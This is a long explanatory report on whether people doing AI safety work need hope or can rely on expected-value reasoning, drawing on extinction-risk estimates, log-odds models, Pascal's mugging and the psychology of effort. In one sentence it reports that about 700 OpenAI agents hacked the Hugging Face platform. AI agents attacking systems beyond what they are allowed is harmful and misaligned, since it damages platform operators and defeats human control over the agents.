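# Hope and Expected-Value Reasoning in AI Safety Work

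## The question, the terms and the argument that hope is redundant

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from harming people. Some people who work on it believe that AI could kill everyone, and a few believe that it probably will. When people ask what keeps them working, one common answer is hope. A rival answer is that even a small chance of saving eight billion people is worth a great deal of effort, and that seeing this is all the motive a person needs. If this expected-value reasoning is enough to motivate people, they don't need hope to keep working.

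Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a clear case of someone in this position. The institute is a Berkeley nonprofit that has long worked on getting advanced AI to do what its makers intend. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago. When a podcast host asked him whether humans would more likely than not be gone within ten years, he said it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". He also said that he does not think this is inevitable and does everything he can to stop it. He cited C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living with the atomic bomb, in which the bomb falls on people playing tennis instead of cowering under desks. Soares would rather those people were lobbying their governments for nonproliferation treaties.

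His pessimism is largely conditional. The book he published in 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent AI built with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. Soares works on the separate question of whether anyone builds it. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Soares told the podcast that he took hope from the incident because some of what he had been arguing had now happened in full view, apparently with no lasting damage. In a post for the book's first anniversary, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's user name) and Sabien (2026) gave away a thousand copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

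### How low people in the field put the odds

Soares's figure is among the gloomier ones that well-known people have given in public. Many of the others became widely known in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the risk of extinction and public attention to the subject surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI could kill all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he also stressed that the risk from current models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising when AI systems help to develop more powerful successors.

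Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several more estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is a wider category than extinction. The figures also cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but all are far below near-certain doom. If Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" means little more than 10, he gives humanity almost a 90% chance of getting through the decade. The motivation of someone with that estimate needs no special explanation, because he is working to prevent a serious risk, as an aviation engineer does.

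Some people distrust the numbers altogether. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes quoting a probability of doom as a way to "make up a number" when there are too many strands to keep in one's head. Axios is milder, and notes that inside a lab a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Low odds of survival are therefore an assumption of the debate about hope, and many people who take the danger seriously would not grant it. The question in this report is what follows for someone who accepts that assumption.

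### The terms

A *credence* is how probable a person thinks something is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not has a credence of perhaps 0.6 in rain.

The *expected value* of an action is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Written out, for an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

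If a raffle ticket costs £3 and has a one in a hundred chance of winning £500, the buyer has a 0.01 probability of being £497 better off and a 0.99 probability of being £3 worse off. The expected value is therefore £4.97 − £2.97, or £2. By this measure the ticket is a good purchase, even though the buyer should expect to lose in the ordinary sense of "expect". The case for safety work at low odds has the same structure, with far larger numbers.

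*Optimism* is thinking that a good outcome is likely, or more likely than others judge it to be from the evidence. A job applicant is an optimist if she is confident of an offer when friends who know the trade give her a one-in-five chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) distinguishes optimism from hope with the example of a miraculous cure, which a patient can hope for while thinking it very unlikely. Milona (2020), in *Philosophy of Hope*, makes the same distinction with the phrase "hoping against hope", which describes someone who badly wants something but does not expect to get it. Such a person has hope but is not optimistic, since nobody can be optimistic about something they believe will probably not happen.

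*Thin hope* is wanting an outcome and believing it possible but not certain. A commuter who hopes the train will be on time may have only this. Philosophers call the view that all hope is thin hope the standard account. Both parts of the belief are necessary. Milona would like to chat with Socrates but does not hope to, because it is impossible, and nobody who is certain that the sun will rise hopes that it will. The account sets no minimum probability. In J. P. Day's 1969 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hoper need only think the outcome has "some degree of probability, however small".

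*Substantial hope* is thin hope plus something further that guides or sustains action. Suppose two people have each written a novel, want equally to see it published, and agree that the chance is about one in fifty. One gets up at five to revise the book because it might be published, while the other leaves it in a drawer. If their desires and beliefs really are equal, something else makes the difference, and this is what substantial hope adds to thin hope.

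The best-known example in the literature comes from the philosopher Adrienne Martin. She imagines two people with terminal cancer, Alan and Bess, who enrol in a trial of an experimental drug. Both know that the chance of a cure is below 1%, and they want a cure equally. As Milona retells the case, Alan says that he hopes the drug will work, but he stresses how poor the odds are and seldom cites the hope as a reason for anything. Bess says that the bare possibility keeps her going, and that one per cent is enough. Philosophers disagree about what Bess has that Alan lacks. Philip Pettit, for instance, holds that substantial hope means acting as if the outcome had a good chance.

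Alan enrols in the same trial as Bess without relying on hope, but his case gives little support to the view that hope is dispensable. His main reason for enrolling is to help future patients with cancer, and a trial can do that even if the drug fails him. He is therefore pursuing a likelier good than the one per cent chance that the drug will work for him. A safety researcher who expects extinction may have no such second goal, because extinction would leave no future people to help.

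### Why the dispute is about substantial hope

People who do safety work at low odds because it might help humanity survive have thin hope, even if some of them say they have no hope and act on expected value alone. An expected-value calculation favours the work only if they value survival above extinction and think the work makes survival more likely. If valuing survival moves them to act, they want it. If they think the work raises the probability of survival at all, they must think that probability is above zero with the work, and because they think survival unlikely, they also put it below one. So they want survival and think it possible but not certain, which is what thin hope means.

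By the same argument, a person without thin hope has no expected-value reason to work for humanity's survival. Such a person either does not care whether humanity survives or gives survival a credence of exactly 0 or exactly 1. If the credence is 0, the enormous stake is multiplied by zero, and if it is 1, there is nothing left to prevent. Other kinds of reasons might remain, such as a promise to colleagues or a wish to go down fighting, and people who expect failure do report such reasons.

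This result depends on a definition that is open to objection. The philosopher Ariel Meirav denies that wanting something and believing it possible ever amount to hope. His example, which Milona discusses, comes from the film *The Shawshank Redemption*. Two prisoners, Andy and Red, want equally to escape and agree that escape is possible, but Andy lives in hope of it while Red despairs and thinks hope threatens his sanity. If Meirav is right, "thin hope" is a misleading name for a state that a despairing person can share, and someone who says "I have no hope, I just multiply" would be telling the truth and would be in Red's position. Still, everyone who acts on a small chance of survival wants survival and believes it possible, so the open question remains whether they need anything more.

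### The redundancy argument

The view that they need nothing more can be set out in four premises.

1. Probabilities and values fix what a person should do under uncertainty.
2. On the probabilities and values at stake, AI safety work is worth doing even when survival is unlikely.
3. A person who judges the work worth doing can be moved by that judgement, and can keep going on it.
4. Hope adds nothing further to the person's reasons or plans, except distortion.

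Therefore someone who reasons by expected value needs no hope to do AI safety work. "Hope" in premise 4 and in the conclusion has to mean substantial hope, since the calculation already includes thin hope.

Premise 1 is a rule about what one ought to do, and it does not include hope as a factor. If Alan and Bess have the same credences and desires, the rule implies that they ought to do the same thing, however differently they feel about the drug. Rejecting the premise requires finding something else that bears on what a person should do. One candidate is a person's attitude to risk, meaning how much weight they give to good but improbable outcomes, apart from how probable and how good they think those outcomes are.

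The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who is unsure how worried to be about AI, gives a worked example of premise 2. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026, immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and then founded an institute to bring in other mathematicians. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains why he joined the institute's advisory panel. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is one thousandth of a world population of a little over eight billion.

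Gowers's calculation does not depend on how likely extinction is. Cutting the risk from 90% to 89.9% saves as many expected lives as cutting it from 10% to 9.9%. Premise 2 requires that the work change the odds of survival, even if those odds are very poor. But the 0.1% reduction is hypothetical, and it describes what a whole profession might achieve. The premise depends on how much one person can change the odds when survival is unlikely, which is a harder question.

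Premise 3 is about psychology, and Gowers's account of himself offers evidence both for and against it. He joined the panel because the stakes were so high, though he had no settled belief about the risk. So a judgement about stakes can move someone to act, at least to join an advisory panel. He also admits that he had long resisted thinking about the subject, for fear of finding moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He compares this with never reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, a book he had heard would turn any reader vegetarian, and continuing to eat meat. He seems to have believed that he would feel bound to act on a judgement once he had made it, which is roughly what premise 3 needs. Yet he avoided that obligation for years by not making the judgement. People are bounded agents, with limited attention, calculation and self-control, and their motivation does not simply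 follow their judgements. Gowers's case is also about starting, while the harder half of the premise is the claim that a person can keep going for years when failure is likely.

Premise 4 has the longest history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if hope cannot contribute anything of its own to practical reasoning but still moves people, it seems to distort their reasoning. Thomas Aquinas, who generally thought well of hope, conceded that inexperience and drunkenness both promote it. Spinoza thought that everything happens by necessity, so hope rests on the false belief that the outcome is open. Seneca held that hope and fear go together like a prisoner and his escort, and advised giving up both for the sake of tranquillity in the present.

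Not all of this supports the argument that hope is redundant. A person can believe with Spinoza that the future is already settled and still use probabilities to describe their own ignorance of it, so his complaint gives them no reason to give up hope in particular. Seneca's cure is too strong, because a person who stopped projecting their thoughts far ahead, as he advises, would give up expected-value calculations as well as hope.

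A more modern case for premise 4 starts from the downside of hoping. Someone who hopes for an outcome singles it out from the other possibilities, and is especially glad if it happens and especially hurt if events fall short of it. Goals also single out an outcome, but they direct effort, which makes success more likely. Hoping harder for good weather doesn't change the weather. It therefore seems better to have a smooth utility function, which values each outcome in proportion to its worth with no sudden jump at the hoped-for point, and to let goals direct effort. This argument is good for outcomes the hoper cannot affect. For outcomes that depend partly on the hoper's own work, it relies on the disputed assumption that hope does not change how much of that work gets done.

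### Justifying the work and sustaining it

The argument's conclusion combines two separate claims. The first is that a person has good enough reason to do the work with or without hope, so hope is not needed to *justify* it. The second is that a person can keep doing the work without hope, so hope is not needed to *sustain* it. The first claim depends on premises 1 and 2 and the part of premise 4 that concerns reasons. The second also needs premise 3, and facts about people could refute it without refuting the first.

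A person can accept either claim and reject the other. A researcher might agree that the expected-value calculation fully justifies her work, yet find that she cannot keep doing it without some hope. She would need hope as she needs sleep, to do the work but not to justify it. Someone else might continue for decades out of habit and loyalty, with no hope at all, and still wonder whether anyone has good reason to spend a life on such long odds unless they are willing to hope. Evidence about effort and persistence can help with the researcher's problem, but resolving the second person's doubt about reasons requires an argument about what makes a long shot worth taking.

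Philosophers have settled neither point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "an open question" whether hope adds anything to human agency, through motivation or reasoning, beyond what the underlying desire contributes. Rioux's *Hope*, a survey of the recent debate, sets out answers on both sides. The philosopher Elizabeth Jackson says that substantial hope motivates people through the desire it involves, which is typically very strong. Martin agrees that hope in itself moves people no more than desire does, but thinks that hopeful people tend to fantasise about success and so find new things to like about it, which strengthens the desire. Cheshire Calhoun disagrees with both. In her view, people act partly on a felt sense of what the future holds, and someone who senses only failure ahead will see present effort as wasted, even while judging that they ought to make it.

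Rioux also questions whether the matched pairs in these stories have equal desires. Bess attends to the possible cure and imagines it, and Alan does not. On one influential theory, attending to something and imagining it are a large part of desiring it, so perhaps the two never wanted the cure equally. That would support premise 4, since the difference between them would lie in desire, without any further ingredient called hope. But hope would still not be safe to discard. If substantial hope is mostly strong desire, a person who gave it up to think more clearly would lose some of the desire that connects the value of survival to what they do.

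## What the expected-value calculation says when survival is unlikely

The expected value of safety work depends on how far the work changes the odds of survival, and on what else the person could do. Suppose a researcher thinks humanity will survive with probability *p*, and that her career would raise this to *p* + Δ. The increase Δ is her marginal contribution. Let *V* be the value of survival, and let *B* be the good she would do in the best alternative career, such as earning money and giving it to charity. If she does safety work, the expected value is (*p* + Δ) × *V*. If she takes the other career, it is *p* × *V* + *B*. The difference between the two is

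value of the work = Δ × *V* − *B*

As in Gowers's calculation, the overall odds of survival do not affect the result, so near-certain doom does not by itself make safety work either pointless or worthwhile.

Elliott Thornley uses a story in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* to argue that a high risk of disaster isn't enough to justify trying to prevent it. At the end of time, God will toss a coin to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to make the coin land the right way in return for your wallet. You should keep your wallet even though the chance of hell is 50%, because the stranger almost certainly can't do what he promises. In the comments, Thornley accepts that a high risk is a better argument when the audience is a government. If doom is likely, it is fairly safe to assume that the United States could do something about it. He calls the same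 assumption about one individual "way too doubtful to leave implicit".

Δ is also a net figure. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* recounts the journalist Dylan Matthews's objection that it is hard to tackle the problem except by doing more AI research, which might bring the disaster closer. If a project has a 60% chance of raising the probability of survival by some amount and a 40% chance of lowering it by the same amount, its expected contribution is only a fifth of that amount. With the percentages reversed, the expected contribution would be negative.

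### The success curve

Although the formula doesn't include *p*, *p* affects how large Δ is likely to be. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 2% chance of survival means odds of 2 to 98. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and in base 2, adding one bit doubles the odds. One bit of improvement raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%, from 1% to about 2%, and from 50% to 67%, since doubling odds of 1 to 1 gives odds of 2 to 1.

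Studying for an exam illustrates why it is sensible to measure progress this way. An extra week of revision matters most to a student near the pass mark and hardly changes the prospects of one far below or far above it. Safety research may work the same way. Suppose humanity survives if the research reaches a certain standard in time, and nobody knows how high the standard is. If the uncertainty follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, then the probability of survival, plotted against progress, forms an S that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Each unit of progress still adds the same number of bits, however hard the problem seems.

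The slope of the curve has a simple form. If *L* is the log-odds in natural logarithms, then

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)), and d*p*/d*L* = *p*(1 − *p*)

A small, fixed increase in the log-odds of survival raises the probability of survival, *p*, in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 at even odds, 0.0196 at 2% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. The same increase therefore raises the probability about a thirteenth as much at 2% as at even odds, and a 250th as much at 0.1%.

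Expected value depends on the absolute change in the probability of survival. People sometimes claim that a person makes more difference when the odds are low, but this is true only of relative change. Adding one in a million to a survival probability of 0.1% increases it by a thousandth of itself, and adding the same amount to 50% increases it by one part in 500,000, but both additions raise expected value equally. If the S-shaped curve is right, the addition takes about 250 times as large a push at 0.1% as at 50%.

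People who disagree about the value of safety work may therefore be disagreeing about where on the curve humanity stands. In 2022 Yudkowsky described the odds as "far underwater in the basement of the logistic success curve", a line that Speyer quotes with concern in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*. Yudkowsky also proposed bits of log-odds as a goal in themselves, but here they only measure the size of a push. Holden Karnofsky, in *Success without dignity*, thinks instead that events could still go many different ways, and that marginal effort is most valuable in that situation. Soares may be nearer to Karnofsky's part of the curve than his reputation suggests. If his "more than 50%" meant a 60% chance of doom, *p*(1 − *p*) would be 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

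Someone whose model makes survival very unlikely should also ask how much she trusts that model. Speyer points out that an estimate made inside one's best model can be much more pessimistic than one's overall estimate, which has to leave room for unknown unknowns. Suppose her model gives survival a 0.1% chance, but she thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong and the real chance of survival is 50%. Her overall credence in survival is then about 2.6%. A given push on the odds is worth about thirteen times what it would be if she were sure of the model, and nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

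### A career at 2% survival

A researcher might put survival at 2% and think that her career would add one in ten million to that probability. The one in ten million is an assumption, though people accept similar odds elsewhere. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes Rob Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer on a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. Ten thousand careers like hers would produce the 0.1% that Gowers imagined mathematicians achieving together.

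Counting only the eight billion people now alive, she saves

0.0000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800 expected lives

If the log-odds model is right, the same push would save very different numbers at other points on the curve.

| Survival odds now | After one full bit of improvement | Expected lives from this one career |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 40 |
| 1% | 2% | about 400 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 800 |
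| 10% | 18% | about 3,700 |
| 50% | 67% | about 10,000 |
| 90% | 95% | about 3,700 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | about 40 |

The table is symmetrical, so someone who is almost sure that humanity will survive has as little to gain from the push as someone who is almost sure that it won't.

To judge whether 800 lives is a lot, she has to compare it with what she could do by donating money. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation prevents the death of one young child for every $3,710 it receives. At that price, saving 800 children costs almost $3 million, or $74,000 a year for forty years. If the price has since risen to $5,000, it costs $4 million. Few people could give that much more than they could on a safety researcher's salary, so for most people premise 2 holds at 2% even if only the living count. At 0.1%,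 the comparison is with saving 40 children, which costs about $150,000 at the 2019 price, or $3,700 a year. Plenty of professionals could give that much more by taking a better-paid job, and on these assumptions they would do more good by donating.

This comparison overstates the charity's value, because someone who expects extinction must also expect it to kill the children whom the bednets save. If humanity has a 2% chance of survival and extinction would otherwise come in ten years, a child who would have lived sixty more years gets about eleven on average. If the people alive today would gain an average of thirty years each from humanity's survival, the 800 expected lives amount to 24,000 years of life, and a donor would have to save about 2,200 children to match them. Pessimism therefore lowers the value of many of the alternatives as well as that of safety work.

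The least well-supported number in the calculation is still Δ. According to a *Summary* of her paper on tiny probabilities, the philosopher Petra Kosonen supposes that AI has only a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next hundred years, and that $1 billion of safety spending would cut this risk by one hundredth of itself, or 1 in 100,000. She means both figures to be conservative. If the chance of survival were 2%, the same shift in log-odds would raise it by about 1 in 5,000. That is about $630 for each expected life among people now living, or about a sixth of the 2019 bednet price. If the researcher's career costs $4 million in salary and overheads, her estimate of one in ten million gives $5,000 per life. The two guesses both look modest, but they differ by a factor of eight. A pessimist may also think the problem is too hard for $1 billion to buy so large a shift, and there is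 no track record of averted extinctions to check any of these figures against.

### Counting future generations

So far *V* has covered only people who are already alive, but many more will be born if humanity survives. Kosonen's calculation assumes a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, so each further thousand years adds about 137 billion people. At 2% survival, the researcher's push adds about 14,000 expected lives for every thousand years that humanity lasts. If humanity lasts a million years, the push adds 14 million expected lives at 2% survival and 700,000 even at 0.1%.

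These additions can reverse the conclusion. Consider an unusually high earner who could give away $7.4 million over her career and save 2,000 children at the 2019 price. If only living people count, and every life counts equally regardless of its length, she should donate. If future people count equally too, safety work is better at 2% odds provided that humanity lasts about another ninety years once past the danger from AI. At 0.1% odds, it has to last about 2,800 years. Kosonen makes her own comparison in *Summary*, estimating that a $10,000 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation saves 2.5 lives and that the same sum spent on AI safety does better if humanity continues for at least 265 years.

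This argument works even if future people count for less than present people. According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Yudkowsky has argued that they need only matter to within some reasonable factor of present people. If each of the next dozen generations is as large as ours and matters a tenth as much, together they still outweigh everyone now living. Some people reject even this reduced weight because they think nobody loses anything by never being born. For them, *V* stays near eight billion and the earlier comparison with bednets still holds.

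Those who do count future people face a different difficulty because *V* has no obvious upper limit. Kosonen thinks it is overconfident to give space settlement or digital minds a negligible probability, and if they are possible, there could be enormously more future lives. With a large enough *V*, any Δ above zero would outweigh any donation, and the argument for safety work starts to look like a trick.

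### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

This trick is called Pascal's mugging. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky invented it in a blog post and Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you give him five dollars. You are almost certain he is lying, but if the number he names is large enough, paying has a higher expected value than refusing, even if the chance that he is telling the truth is tiny.

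If that is absurd, it counts against premise 1, which holds that probabilities and values determine what a person should do. Problems like this are well known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value among four major challenges to the standard theory, along with incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

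Wilkinson thinks the absurd-looking conclusion is correct. He defines *fanaticism* as the view that, for any probability above zero and any modest good, some finite prize is so large that having that chance of winning it is better than having the modest good for sure. In his main example, you can donate $2,000 to one of two charities. The first will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. Expected value favours the second, which studies how to compute with positronium, an exotic form of matter, and has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of using your donation to bring infinitely many blissful lives into existence.

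Wilkinson also finds this counterintuitive, but he distrusts the intuition. In experiments, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 rate of false positives as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. Other subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings matter more for AI safety than for positronium, because they show that people mishandle probabilities of around 1%, which is where many pessimists put survival. A feeling that 2% is as good as nothing therefore deserves little trust. It is less clear that the findings discredit an intuition about one chance in 10^100.

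*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a stronger reason to take fanaticism seriously. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years at a slightly lower probability. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the probability of getting it by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

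Every way out of the paradox requires accepting something implausible. One can be *reckless*, and accept that the last ticket is better than the first. One can be *timid*, and hold that at some point a slight loss of probability outweighs any gain in the prize, however large. Or one can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity has strange implications, even though it sounds like common sense. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid theory might hold that a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number of people is no better than this. Suppose an improved machine saves 10,000 people, except that one time in a hundred it partly fails and saves only 999. This machine is surely better. A further improvement saves 100,000 people normally and 998 when it fails. After a thousand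 such improvements, the machine saves nobody when it fails and an inconceivable number otherwise, and the chance of that success is 9.9%. Every step was an improvement, so the final machine must be better than the original, which contradicts the timid theory.

Recklessness has problems too, and one of them affects premise 2. A person who will give up any sure good for a small enough chance of a large enough prize must also prefer any chance of infinite value to every finite good. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that such a person would in practice have to spend all their time looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. Those differences might favour theology or positronium rather than AI safety. So fanaticism is a poor foundation for premise 2, even if fanaticism is true.

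Philosophers still disagree about fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that general principles behind the recent arguments for fanaticism are inconsistent with it, although restricted versions of them support it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that it is untenable to hold the opposite position, that one should never give up a great enough sure good for a tiny chance of something better. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should settle for a middle position in which neither option has to be better.

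### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct response to the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Bradley Monton defends this rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, warning that people who don't follow it will sometimes make choices that will very probably ruin them needlessly. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* adds that evidence is often too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a determinate probability. The worked example is open to this objection, since nobody could show that the researcher's contribution is one in ten million rather than one in a billion.

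In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen describes several proposed thresholds below which a probability counts as very small. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, a risk sensible people ignore. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks the choice is partly subjective. The researcher's one in ten million is well below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but 200 million times higher than Monton's.

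The simple form of the rule doesn't work, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely it is described. "Humanity survives" might have a 2% chance while each particular way of surviving has a chance below any threshold, so ignoring them one by one would mean ignoring survival altogether. Beckstead and Thomas therefore formulate a better rule, *tail discounting*, which ignores an outcome, except to break ties, if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the threshold. They ultimately reject this rule as another kind of timidity.

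Under tail discounting, survival at 2% or even 0.1% stays in the researcher's calculation whether or not she takes the job, because both probabilities are above even Buffon's high threshold of 1 in 10,000. Her additional one in ten million counts in full, because the threshold applies to the chance of survival and not to the difference she makes. The rule may sooner remove a spectacular future within survival, such as one with trillions of digital minds, if that future's own probability is too low. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) concludes that discounting small probabilities leaves the case for prioritising the far future intact, and the 265-year figure suggests that the case does not depend on spectacular futures.

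### Whose probability has to be tiny

Defenders of safety work have long given a similar answer to the charge of Pascal's mugging. A comment on the post *Pascal's wager is defined by low probabilities not by large payoffs* argues that in any large project that either succeeds or fails, each unit of effort has only a small chance of mattering, which is unavoidable and harmless. The reasoning becomes Pascalian only if the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny probability and someone uses a huge payoff to end the discussion. A survival chance of a few percent is too high to meet the first condition.

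In Thornley's story about the coin, the chance of heaven was 50%, but it was still a mugging because the relevant probability is the chance that *you* make the difference. Thornley thinks this chance is high enough in AI safety, since most readers are within about four degrees of separation of presidents and the heads of AI companies. That is weak evidence, because millions of other people are equally close and most have no effect on these leaders' decisions.

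Comparisons with ordinary precautions are more useful, up to a point. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, notes that the probability of an asteroid large enough to kill everyone arriving is roughly one in a million to one in ten million per century, and that most people are glad someone is watching for it. He claims only that Pascalian worries are out of place at probabilities of one in a million or above, and the researcher's contribution falls slightly below that range. Speyer puts the risk of a serious crash on a short drive at about one in a hundred million, and wearing a seatbelt is still sensible. But putting on a seatbelt takes a second, far less than the forty years of a career. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes this objection to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who had used the same comparison. The seatbelt example does not show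 that a sacrifice of any size is justified for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. One commenter on *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* would be uncomfortable building a life around even a 10% chance.

A critic who argues from the small size of one person's contribution has to discount tiny differences between options as well as unlikely outcomes. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument and answers it with an example that *Summary* describes. An asteroid is approaching, and many cheap defences are available. Each has a very low chance of working, but if enough are launched, the asteroid will almost certainly miss. Someone who ignores tiny differences would launch none. A comment on Thornley's post applies the same reasoning to safety researchers, arguing that ten thousand altruists would want to live in a world where they reduce the risk together.

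A commenter on *Summary* replies that this appeal to the group is hard to justify for a utilitarian, who is supposed to compare the options actually open to her, and what ten thousand people could do together is not one of them. This is a good point, but the No Difference Argument still fails. The person with one interceptor can compare a world where the asteroid is slightly more likely to hit with one where it is slightly less likely, and prefer the safer world if she gives up little for it. She doesn't need a theory of collective action to do this, as long as she is thinking about how the world will go and not about her own part in it.

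The asteroid example is also more hopeful than the situation of someone who expects extinction, because the full set of defences in the example makes success almost certain. If the chance of survival is 2%, it would take about 136,000 careers like the researcher's to add a single bit, which would raise that chance to 3.9%. Anyone who joined such an effort would have to accept that the whole effort would probably fail.

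### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Many people dislike these odds because they want their own lives to have done some good, not because they hold a theory about small probabilities. A career with a 99.99999% chance of making no difference to survival offers little prospect of that. In *On the desire to make a difference* (2024), Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that benevolence is fundamentally a desire for the world to be better, and that wanting to be the one who improves it is a different desire. They argue that when people combine this second desire with caution about risk, it can lead them to choose what is worse for everyone.

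Suppose twelve miners are trapped, and a coin toss will decide how many get out. If nobody intervenes, none get out on heads and ten get out on tails. You can send a rope, which saves one extra miner either way, or divert the pumps, so that twelve get out on heads and one on tails. The rope gives an even chance of one survivor or eleven, while the pumps give an even chance of one or twelve, which is plainly better. But if you look only at your own contribution, the rope is certain to save one person, while the pumps either save twelve or cause nine deaths, so a cautious person who cares about making a difference will send the rope.

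If everyone in a group has this preference for certainty, the group can save fewer lives. Suppose ten thousand donors can each save one life for certain or take an independent 1% chance of saving two hundred. They will save ten thousand people if they all play safe, but almost certainly close to twenty thousand if they all gamble. Wilkinson uses this kind of averaging to answer Monton's argument that a person lives only once and may never see a long shot succeed. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, and across all of them long shots do succeed. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* similarly argues for treating each choice as part of a longer series, over which all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value.

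Averaging gives much less support to work on AI extinction risk. The donors' gambles are independent, so some donors' wins offset others' losses. Safety researchers are all betting on the same event, which happens only once. If humanity dies out, they all lose, and there are no further trials to average over. The argument's point about motives still holds. Someone who turns down safety work because she would probably not be the one who saved the world is not being more benevolent than someone who takes it. She could still have a benevolent reason to turn it down, if she thinks it is better to save 800 children for certain than to make extinction very slightly less likely. That preference is about how much risk to accept on the world's behalf, and expected value alone cannot show that it is wrong.

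### When premise 2 holds

The case for safety work is most secure when the chance of survival is at least a few percent and a person can realistically expect to raise it by at least one in ten million, after allowing for the harm the work might do. The work then does more good than donating, even if only people now alive count, unless that person could otherwise give away millions of dollars. This case doesn't rely on fanaticism, and tail discounting doesn't weaken it. It relies on premise 1 only in assuming that a small increase in the chance of survival is worth a proportionate share of eight billion lives.

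If the chance of survival is around 0.1%, whether the work beats a good alternative depends on future generations. A few thousand more years of ordinary human history would usually be enough to favor the work. If the odds are far lower, say one in a billion, a push of the size in the worked example raises the chance of survival by about five in a quadrillion. That saves an expected 0.00004 of a life among people alive today, and only an astronomically large future could make it compete with a single bednet donation. Speyer is right that, at such odds, appealing to how bright the future could be is as Pascalian as the mugger's threat.

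## How low odds and hope affect human effort: the evidence

Premise 3 is that judging safety work worth doing can motivate people to do it and keep them going. This would be doubtful if people try less when success is unlikely, no matter how much is at stake, and if hope restores the lost effort.

The experiments and surveys below involve students solving puzzles, people reading charity appeals, protesters, and members of the public answering questions about climate change. None included AI safety workers.

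### How expectations enter into effort

Psychologists often explain motivation with *expectancy-value* models. In the simplest version, a person's motivation to do something is the product of how likely they think success is and how much they value it:

motivation = expectancy × value

A student won't revise for an exam she is certain to fail, or for one whose result doesn't matter to her. In *The Psychology of Hope*, a Flinders University doctoral thesis, Bury (2017) accepts that the link between expectation and motivation is robust, but points out that people still run liberal campaigns in conservative electorates and undergo painful treatment for cancers that few patients survive.

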